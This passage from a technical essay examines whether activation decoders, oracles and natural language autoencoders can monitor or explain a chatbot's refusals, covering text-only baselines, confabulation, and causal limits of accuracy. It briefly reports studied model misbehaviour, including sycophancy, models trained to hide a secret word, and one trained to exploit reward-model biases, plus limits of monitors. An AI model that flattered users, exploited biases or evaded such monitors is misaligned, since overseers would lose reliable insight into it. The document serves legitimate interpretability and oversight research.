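| x₁ only (wrong) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

The wrong model predicts better, but it would be a mistake to conclude from its lower error that x₂ has no effect. Twenty observations are too few to estimate such a small effect reliably. The standard error is about 0.22, more than twice the coefficient, so if the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

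Shmueli cites a general result by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007) for linear models. A model that leaves out q predictors has a lower expected error than the true model when

qσ² > β₂ᵀ X₂ᵀ (I − H₁) X₂ β₂

Here X₂ contains the sample's values of the omitted predictors, and β₂ contains their true coefficients. The matrix I − H₁ removes whatever the remaining predictors can reproduce, so the right-hand side measures the part of the omitted predictors' contribution that the others can't replace. In the example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The wrong model is likely to predict better when the data are very noisy, the omitted coefficients are small, the predictors are highly correlated, the sample is small, or the omitted predictors have a narrow range.

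This shows that the better predictor isn't always closer to the truth. It doesn't mean that false models usually predict better, and in the example the false model's advantage is less than 4% of the error.

### Breiman's case for prediction

Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that statisticians made the opposite mistake of trusting explanations that nobody had tested by prediction. He divided the profession into two cultures. One assumes that a particular kind of model, such as a linear regression, generated the data, and estimates its coefficients. The other treats the process that generated the data as unknown and looks for any function that predicts its results. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture.

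Breiman objected that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, which may be a poor copy of nature's. The usual checks often fail to reveal this. In a simulated problem with seven dimensions, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the data were extremely nonlinear. Breiman proposed testing the model on new cases and judging how well it imitates nature by how closely its predictions match the actual outcomes. Huang and colleagues rely on much the same idea when they write that a decoder's competence implies understanding.

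One of Breiman's examples supports this idea. It uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables each. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, had an error rate of 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But a logistic regression with only those two variables was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than always predicting survival. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, cut the error rate to 12.3% and pointed to variables 12 and 17. A forest using either variable alone had an error rate of 14.3%. The more accurate method had found more informative variables, and a doctor who trusted the regression without checking its accuracy would have been misled about which variables mattered.

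However, variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and using both was no better than using one. The forest's accuracy doesn't show which of them affects survival, or whether either does. Breiman measured a variable's importance by shuffling its values among patients and counting the extra errors. This tests how much the forest relies on the variable for its predictions, not whether the variable affects survival. Breiman also noted that very different equations often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest.

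In comments published with Breiman's article, the statistician Brad Efron wrote that prediction alone "is only occasionally sufficient", and noted that the hepatitis study had also aimed to understand the disease. David Cox, another statistician, objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. One of his examples was predicting how much US cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed that it is reasonable to build a model using subject-matter knowledge when there is too little data for a direct prediction, but he rejected what he took to be Cox's wider view, that algorithmic methods are useful only for short-term forecasts.

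The X-ray question is about an intervention, but Breiman's measure of accuracy applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the data. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Pearl recalls first reading the article as an attempt to distinguish models that describe data from models of the process behind them, although the word "cause" did not appear in it. On the hepatitis evidence, Breiman seems right to treat poor accuracy as a reason to distrust an explanation, but high accuracy is a much weaker reason to believe one.

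### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions require only a prediction, not an explanation. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth doing only if rain dances cause rain.

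They express the difference with a payoff π that depends on an action X₀ and an outcome Y. The effect of the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action. It depends on Y, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit of changing the outcome, and it contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the action on Y. This effect is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change whether it rains, so the decision to take one requires only a prediction. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. Decisions like the umbrella one are called prediction policy problems.

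Their real example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from before the surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after the operation. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 43.5% according to the paper's table. (The text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits better with its statement that this group accounted for 10% of futile operations.)

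A simulation reassigned the operations planned for the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients, without anyone needing to know why the high-risk patients were likely to die. This avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year, but it also postponed surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived.

The researchers had to check separately that this was an umbrella problem, because the accuracy of the forecast couldn't show that it was. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them, in which case the decision to operate would have affected the outcome. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, using signs such as how often they had seen a doctor about joint pain, and found no meaningful difference.

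For a chatbot, sending a conversation to a human reviewer when a decoder flags it is like taking an umbrella, while changing the activations to make the model refuse is like a rain dance. Prediction can be very valuable for umbrella decisions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each provided a "free lunch", with large benefits and no net cost to the government. The paper treated this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for immediate expansion.

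To improve predictions, machine learning methods often add a penalty for large coefficients, which introduces bias to reduce variance, and choose the size of the penalty by testing on held-back data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without many further assumptions, methods tuned this way offer few useful guarantees about the coefficients. The same applies to the weights of a linear probe. A large weight on one activation helps the probe predict refusals, but it is not an estimate of how much that activation contributes to them.

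### Combining the two aims

Shmueli treats explanation and prediction as two dimensions on which a model can do well or badly independently, and recommends that researchers report both. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) similarly classifies research by whether it estimates causal effects and whether it tests predictions. The four resulting categories translate easily into questions about refusals.

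| | Does not estimate causal effects | Estimates causal effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Does not test predictions** | How often did the model refuse last month? | Does changing these activations change the refusal rate? |
| **Tests predictions** | Will the model refuse the next request of a familiar kind? | If we change these activations, how often will the model refuse a new kind of request? |

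Hofman and colleagues call work in the bottom right-hand corner integrative modelling and want to see more of it. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of their article, such work is rare, and one way to encourage it is to test a model in a different domain from the one that produced it. This test is much harder than ordinary held-out accuracy because the explanation has to predict the result of a change in circumstances it has not covered before.

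Watts, Beck and colleagues argue in *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality* that prediction is also useful to people who have no interest in forecasting. A causal explanation implies that certain things will happen under certain conditions, so if they don't, the explanation is wrong somewhere. Shmueli adds that a good predictive model is a benchmark, since an explanation that predicts much worse must be leaving something out. For instance, Huang and colleagues' decoder did far better on one jailbreak disguise without its bottleneck, so the 16 concepts were evidently missing much of the relevant information, however sensible their labels looked.

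### Where neural networks differ

Much of this debate was about surveys, patient records and other data that are expensive to collect, but an interpretability researcher can run the subject model on as many prompts as the budget allows. In the example with two predictors, the true and wrong models are equally accurate at 100 observations, and the true model is more accurate with more data. At 10,000 observations, its expected error is 1.0002, compared with 1.0101 for the wrong model. Shmueli quotes Konishi and Kitagawa, who write that with unlimited or noiseless data there may be no significant difference between finding the true structure and making good predictions.

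However, whether data is effectively "unlimited" depends on the number of weights. With p uncorrelated predictors and plenty of data, the estimation variance is roughly pσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 activations per token, so with a noise variance of 1, an ordinary regression on all of them would need about 410,000 examples to reduce the estimation variance to 0.01. Labelled examples of a behaviour can be much scarcer than that. Kazei's main set of questions yielded only 549. The trade-off between bias and variance still matters for probes trained on so few examples.

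More data does nothing about hidden common causes. Suppose that Z affects both X and Y, while X has no effect on Y:

X = Z + u and Y = Z + ε

Suppose X = Z + u and Y = Z + ε, where Z, u and ε are independent and each has variance 1. A regression of Y on X has a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1/2, and X accounts for a quarter of the variation in Y. With a million observations, the estimated slope will be very close to 1/2, but setting X to a new value will not change Y. With unlimited data, we would know precisely how X and Y vary together in the cases we observe, which is enough to forecast Y in similar cases. In a neural network, an earlier layer can be a common cause like Z.

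Shmueli notes that experiments, when researchers can run them, are a much better source of evidence for causal explanation. Social scientists often have to rely on associations because an experiment would be impossible or unethical. They can't, for example, change a person's health to see whether the number of doctor's visits changes. Interpretability researchers rarely have that excuse, because they can edit a language model's activations.

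Some experiments on networks still require too much computing power, especially those that involve training. Changing the input to a finished network only requires running it again, but changing a training setting means training the whole network again. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied how training settings affect an image classifier's outputs and the explanations that standard methods give for them. To avoid retraining, they used 30,000 very small networks that other researchers had already trained with randomly chosen settings. The explanations depended less on the classifier's output in the best-performing networks than in weaker ones.

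Full access to a network also doesn't remove the gap between constructs and measurements that Shmueli starts from. The researcher knows every number in the network and the exact calculation that connects them, but none of those numbers is "harmfulness". The researcher has to decide which pattern of activations stands for it, usually using requests that people or other models have labelled.

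## Does the accuracy come from the model being read?

Suppose the chatbot's decoder outputs "the request is harmful", and the chatbot does refuse. The decoder may have picked up a classification that the subject model computed, or it may have recovered the user's words from the activations and classified them itself. Most concept decoders are also language models, so before they receive any activations they have already learned that chatbots usually refuse to explain how to make nerve agents. A right answer can therefore come from the subject model's computation, the input text or the decoder's earlier training, and held-out accuracy doesn't show which.

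The difference matters most when the subject model changes. If a retrained chatbot stopped refusing, a decoder that relied on the text and its own training would keep predicting refusals.

### What activations can add to the text

The activations that a decoder reads before the answer starts depend only on the input text and the model's weights. Anyone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could calculate them. In the information theory of Claude Shannon, this gives an inequality:

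I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the text, A the activations and Y the model's behaviour. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In this sense, a given model's activations contain no information about its behaviour that the text lacks.

The inequality assumes that we know which model is responding. Two models with different weights can respond differently to the same text, and their activations may reveal which model it is. Some of the cleanest tests of decoders rely on this.

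Shannon's measure also ignores the cost of working something out. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a particular reader:

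I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. H_V(Y given X) is the reader's average surprise at the outcome Y when using the best of those methods on X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to what happened. H_V(Y) is the same average without X. The usable information in X about Y is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y given X). Processing X can increase it, which is impossible for Shannon's measure. For example, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases the usable information in it.

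Suppose users write to the chatbot in a cipher that it can read but a monitoring program can't. Half the requests are harmful, and the chatbot refuses exactly those. The monitor can only guess which requests will be refused, so its average surprise is 1 bit with or without the text, which means the text gives it no usable information. A decoder that reads the chatbot's activations, gives each prediction a 92% probability and is right 92% of the time has an average surprise of 0.4 bits. It therefore gets 0.6 bits of usable information from the activations, even though by Shannon's measure they contain no information beyond what is in the text.

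So a decoder's advantage over a reader of the text must come from work that the subject model has done and the reader can't easily repeat. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what one source adds to another. For a decoder, this is the drop in surprise when a reader who already has the text also receives the activations. To estimate it, researchers need to know how well the reader would predict from the text alone.

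### A baseline that reads only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using questions from earlier evaluations of decoders. In one task, the subject model reads a fragment of text about a dish such as paella, and the decoder has to name the dish's country of origin. In other tasks, the decoder has to name a country's currency, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker or a star's constellation.

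Li and colleagues tested a LatentQA decoder and an older method called Patchscopes, which requires no training. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy of the subject model while the copy processes an unfinished sentence, such as "The country of origin for", and the copy then completes the sentence. For the baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the subject model the text and the question, but no activations.

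| Reader | Receives | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentQA decoder | All activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did at least as well on average as either decoder, although the scoring favoured the decoders. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to be wordy. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the copy, 32 in Llama's case, and got credit if any of them was right. Patchscopes was also unstable. Running the same evaluation in a different order raised its average on Llama from 0.38 to 0.49. The LatentQA decoder did beat the text-only model on Llama's two sports tasks, by seven and eight percentage points.

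Decoders may still use the subject model's computation, but these results show that the questions are a poor test of whether they do. A reader with the text and some general knowledge can answer the questions just as well.

But a decoder doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether one could recover it from activations. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce each one from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations of every token, it did so almost word for word. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the structure of a sentence but changed details, such as a release date of "May 2, 2003" that became "September 23, 2003". An ordinary Llama then answered the same questions using the reconstructions made from every token's activations, and again averaged 0.64. A decoder could therefore have reached the LatentQA score by recovering the text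 and answering from general knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

### Facts about invented people

A better test uses facts that the subject model has learned and the decoder has not. Li and colleagues built one, called PersonaQA. They trained models on biographies and interviews of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then gave the trained model the words "My name is" followed by a person's name, and a decoder that had never seen the biographies had to supply the facts about that person.

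In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, so that Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The LatentQA decoder for Llama named the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts, so that Aziz came from France, this fell to 3%. They also created a fantasy version, with people from places like Veloria who play zephyrball, and both decoders scored zero on all six of its attributes. Yet the subject model had learned many of these facts. It completed sentences about the fantasy people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

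Li and colleagues then scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original, stereotypical facts. Its answers matched the original country 94% of the time, so the decoder was giving the country that the name suggested rather than the one the subject model had learned.

Li and colleagues conclude that decoders often fall back on their own knowledge, which is probably true here. But the subject model had the same early training as the decoder and may still have associated Aziz with Pakistan, so the stereotype could have come from the activations. The scores of zero on fantasy facts are also ambiguous, because a decoder that has never encountered the word "Veloria" may be unable to produce it, whatever the activations contain.

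#### A decoder that knows more than its subject

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the fantasy world and paired it with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on it. They reasoned that a faithful decoder should score zero, since the Llama contained none of these facts. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%.

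These scores should be compared with guessing, though, rather than with zero. The dataset had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a decoder that had learned the list and picked at random would be right at least 10% of the time. The 12% for country is about what guessing would give. The 45% for food is well above 10%, but the test covered only 40 people, so a few common dishes could account for much of the difference. The Patchscopes figures are even harder to interpret, because 32 independent guesses among ten answers would include the right one 97% of the time.

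The same decoder averaged 24% across the six attributes with a subject model that had learned the facts and 27% with the one that hadn't. Whether the subject model had learned the facts made no visible difference, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion better than the comparison with zero does. But a linear probe also scored only 25% on the model that had learned them, so these activations may have contained little readable information about the facts.

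### Secrets that are only in the weights

Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their activation oracles on questions whose answers never appear in the input. They built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled facts. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, not from the copies that had learned these biographies. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for an oracle trained on the full data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there.

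They also used 20 copies of a model, each trained to help users guess a different secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time on average. The input text and general knowledge can't easily explain the 21%, because the word depends on which copy the oracle is reading.

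In a third test, the prompt contained a hidden instruction in base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. The oracle described the instruction correctly 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. As in the cipher example, the text contains the answer, but the subject model has already decoded it.

So activation oracles can get information from the subject model that isn't in its input. They don't do this reliably, and the information isn't always privileged in the strict sense, which excludes anything one could learn by questioning the model. The subject models in the PersonaQA test correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, so asking them would have worked much better than reading their activations. In the base64 test, simple prompting tricks also got more out of the model than the oracle did.

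Anthropic also warns that the oracles may be too expressive. A subject model might encode several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could combine those clues and output "Irish", wrongly suggesting that the subject model had made the inference.

#### Complaints and improvements

Other researchers who tried the oracles in early 2026 found them hard to use. Bauer and colleagues summarise complaints that the oracles invented details, gave answers too vague to be wrong, and could often succeed just by recovering nearby text. In some tests, the oracles were also close to chance at detecting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

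Bauer and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result mostly to how the answers were scored. The oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 0.50 in the researchers' own test. But the probability of "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct. The same oracle reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen case where "Yes" was correct had an 83% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen case where "No" was correct.

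Bauer and colleagues raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, by changing the training data, the layers used and the strength of the inserted activations. A combined score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Asking the same question repeatedly also helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this covered only 19.4% of cases.

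One of the benchmark's tests checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it is given activations for identical tokens that followed different text. The new oracles did much better on this test. That rules out an oracle that reads only the words at those positions, but not one that recovers the earlier text, since the activations contain traces of that text too.

Bauer and colleagues report the most directly relevant comparison in a footnote. Early in the project, they trained a second version of the oracle on the same objective, but gave it the full preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well. They were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence, but they note that if it held on every task, oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

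*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that models showed on ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find which changes affected the behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading parameters. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It read the transcript and, in some conditions, could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two subject models, and the result was the same with other predictor models.

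Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Narrow training leaves a concept in the activations, such as a secret word, that stands out because it is absent from the prompt. Some feature of the prompt usually causes ordinary behaviour, and a predictor with the transcript already has access to that feature. A tool's success on planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that it will help with behaviour that nobody planted.

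### Fluent and false

Natural language autoencoders make the problem easy to see because they produce several paragraphs about each activation, and readers can check much of that text against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of ordinary text and judge them. A substantial share were false, but claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

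When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at more than one position were more likely to be true. They advise looking for themes in the explanations and giving more weight to a specific claim if it keeps appearing.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations, and these claims took up more than half of each tool's output. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet a model that read only the explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96%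 of the time.

Not all of these claims are confabulations, because an explanation can correctly report what the subject model expects to write next even if the input doesn't support it. The figures therefore overstate how often the tools are wrong about the subject model, but the invented names show that many of the claims are false.

Such unreliable text can still predict well because the reconstructor only needs text that distinguishes one activation from another, and a wrong name can still indicate "a passage giving someone's real name". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proves that an autoencoder's explanations can be almost useless for telling a true account of a conversation from a falsified one, even when the autoencoder is optimal by its training objective and its explanations match activations to conversations perfectly. The proof doesn't show that such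 cases are typical, but the trained autoencoders in the paper's experiments also did poorly at separating true accounts from false ones.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Rewarding the text instead for narrowing down the possible activations kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also developed extensions that reduce false claims, but found that long training could make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

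All of these checks cover only what anyone could learn by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their confabulation results don't cover claims about the model's thinking, and that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their informativeness tests.

They also tested an autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit biases described in a fictitious Oxford study. Its explanations sometimes named the study, although neither the prompts nor the autoencoder's training texts mentioned it. But the autoencoder started as a copy of this model, so its own weights contained the information. Either way, the tool revealed something the subject model had learned, which may be enough for an auditor. One could test whether the activations contained the information by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku into the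 same autoencoder and checking whether it still mentions Oxford.

### Controls from earlier work on probes

Researchers faced a simpler version of this problem with probes. A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any task from activations that identify the input, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the subject model computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a meaningless task. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each distinct word a random label, which the probe can only memorise. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

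selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes turned out to be more selective than small neural networks that labelled parts of speech about equally accurately.

The measure has its own problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, for instance, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was very selective. The paper's explanation is that the activations can contain what the control task requires, because they identify the word and the random label depends only on the word.

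A control is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from one run of a model into another will lead it to the right answer. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other. A team testing predictions of refusals could similarly shuffle the labels among requests on the same topic.

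Another control is to use a subject model that has not been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the concepts got label scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on its input. A concept that responds to the word "poison" is easy to label and predict, even in a network that does nothing useful with the word.

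*SAEBench* (2025) found a slightly larger gap in label scores between trained and random networks, and trained networks did clearly better on most tests that use labelled data, such as predicting a known property from a few concepts. Even so, a high label score is poor evidence that a concept plays a part in anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline.

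### What a decoder should pass first

A safety team should rule out other explanations for a decoder's accuracy before treating it as evidence about the subject model.

| Other source of right answers | Control | Result the decoder needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | A rule that picks from the possible answers, with as many attempts as the decoder | Clearly better than the rule |
| The input text | An identical reader with the same training, given the full text instead of activations | Clearly better than the text reader |
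| The decoder's own knowledge | The same questions with activations from an unrelated input | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| Patterns that training did not create | The same method on a network with random weights | Clearly better on the trained model |
| A shortcut in the test set | Labels shuffled among cases that share the suspected shortcut | Clearly better with the real labels |

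A decoder that is only as accurate as the text reader could still work well as an alarm, but its accuracy would be evidence about the requests rather than the chatbot. The text reader also needs the same training as the decoder, because otherwise a difference in their accuracy might come from the training rather than the activations.

The team can also run the decoder on two versions of the chatbot, neither of which it has trained on, and look only at requests that one version refuses and the other answers. A reader that sees only the text has to make the same prediction for both versions, so it will be right exactly half the time. Each version should refuse about half of these requests, because otherwise the decoder could do well just by recognising the stricter version. If the decoder is right 80% of the time on such a set, it must be getting information about refusals from the activations.

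## Why an accurate decoder does not reveal causes

The information that a decoder reads from the activations may play no part in the chatbot's refusals, and two imaginary chatbots show why accuracy cannot settle whether it does. In both, half of the requests contain a cue, such as the name of a weapon. Let U be 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. The activations contain a concept h, labelled "harmful request", which always equals U. Y is 1 when the chatbot refuses. The chatbots differ only in what determines Y:

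Chatbot A: h = U and Y = U ⊕ E

Chatbot B: h = U and Y = h ⊕ E

In 8% of cases, the random error E equals 1, and ⊕ E then flips the value. Chatbot A's refusals therefore copy the cue 92% of the time, and the concept has no effect on them. Chatbot B's refusals copy the concept 92% of the time.

A decoder that predicts a refusal whenever h is 1 is right 92% of the time for either chatbot. Testing more requests would not tell the chatbots apart, because each combination of U, h and Y occurs as often in one chatbot as in the other. For example, the cue, the concept and a refusal occur together in 46% of requests to each.

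Suppose an engineer forces h to 0 and leaves the requests unchanged. Chatbot A still follows the cue, so it refuses half of the requests, as before. Chatbot B refuses only 8%.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder's accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Refusal rate with h forced to 0 | 50% | 8% |
| Refusal rate with h forced to 1 | 50% | 92% |
| Decoder's accuracy with h forced to 0 | 50% | 92% |

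A safety team could make chatbot B refuse more often by raising h, but raising h in chatbot A would not change how often it refuses. The team could not tell from the decoder's accuracy which chatbot it had.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one of Pearl's three levels are almost never enough to answer all the questions at the next level.

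Their theorem is about structural causal models. Each model has a rule for computing each variable from other variables and outside factors, and a probability distribution for the outside factors. Both chatbots fit this description, with U and E as the outside factors. M ∼₁ N means that models M and N agree on every associational statement, M ∼₂ N that they agree on every interventional statement, and M ∼₃ N that they agree on every counterfactual statement. The two chatbots satisfy A ∼₁ B but not A ∼₂ B.

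Level j "collapses" to a lower level i for a model M if

for every model N, M ∼ᵢ N implies M ∼ⱼ N

If level j collapsed to level i, data from level i would answer every question at level j, because any model that fitted the data would give the right answers. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

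For every model, without exception, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, the proof constructs the other model by making them all depend on a single outside factor instead, much as chatbot A replaces the link from h to Y with a link from U.

An association need not have the same sign as the causal effect. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, patients who take a drug are 43 percentage points more likely to survive than patients who don't, because doctors give it to those it suits. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. In another example, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. So a concept could be more common when a model refuses and still make refusal less likely. It could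 also affect refusals without being correlated with them.

Experiments don't settle every counterfactual question either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a patient who dies after taking a treatment that has no effect on average. Two causal models fit every observation and experiment, but the patient would have survived without the treatment in only one of them.

#### Which assumptions would settle the matter

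The theorem means that causal conclusions from observational data need assumptions that the data cannot supply. Researchers often state these assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The theorem doesn't rule out causal conclusions from observational data, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

If we assume that anything influencing h affects Y only through h, the refusal rate after forcing h to 0 would equal the 8% rate among requests where h is already 0. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because the prompt influences every part of the computation.

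It is safer to assume only that someone has measured all the common causes. If U is the only one, then

P(Y given do(h)) = Σᵤ P(Y given h, u) · P(u)

The formula compares requests that have the same cue but different values of h. It fails for the two chatbots because h always equals U, so no such requests exist. Suppose instead that h differed from U in a random 5% of requests. A test of 1,000 requests would then include about 50 where the two differ. In those cases, refusals would usually follow the cue in chatbot A and the concept in chatbot B, and the formula would correctly give 50% and 8%.

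Researchers do not have to rely on assumptions about what causes a neural network's behaviour. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can calculate any causal quantity by simulating them, and a developer with all of a network's weights can do this. The theorem therefore limits what an accuracy test can show, but not what researchers can learn about the network. Experiments on activations can still mislead in other ways.

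### Legal liability and calendar dates

Huang and colleagues used their decoder to explain two behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The decoder's evidence was similar for both, but only one explanation had support from an intervention.

Huang and colleagues first examined refusal. They gave Llama 50 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Llama refused and typically cited the user's safety. The researchers then asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason for the refusal.

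To check this surprising answer, Huang and colleagues looked at the concepts that the decoder had received. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility". A separate pipeline had written the labels, so the researchers treat the agreement as independent evidence that the model's representations contain legal concerns.

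Even if they are right, a concept can be present without affecting refusals, as in chatbot A. Huang and colleagues did not check for an effect by suppressing the concept and counting how many requests Llama still refused.

The 48 cases are also weak evidence that legal concerns are present. The concept's label starts with "tokens like '.'", so it may often respond to punctuation. We would need to know how often the same concept is active on harmless prompts, and Huang and colleagues don't give that rate in their discussion of the case. If it were active on 45 of 50 harmless prompts, it would be only 1.07 times as common on the harmful ones (96% against 90%), and the 48 cases would be almost no evidence of legal concerns. If it were active on 5 of 50, it would be 9.6 times as common on the harmful ones.

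Even the higher ratio could be explained by the topic of the requests. Many are about crimes, including bank robbery, identity theft and forging passports, so a concept related to law might be active for that reason. The question may also have influenced the decoder, because it offered a choice between concern for the user and concern for the assistant itself, and legal liability is a natural example of the second.

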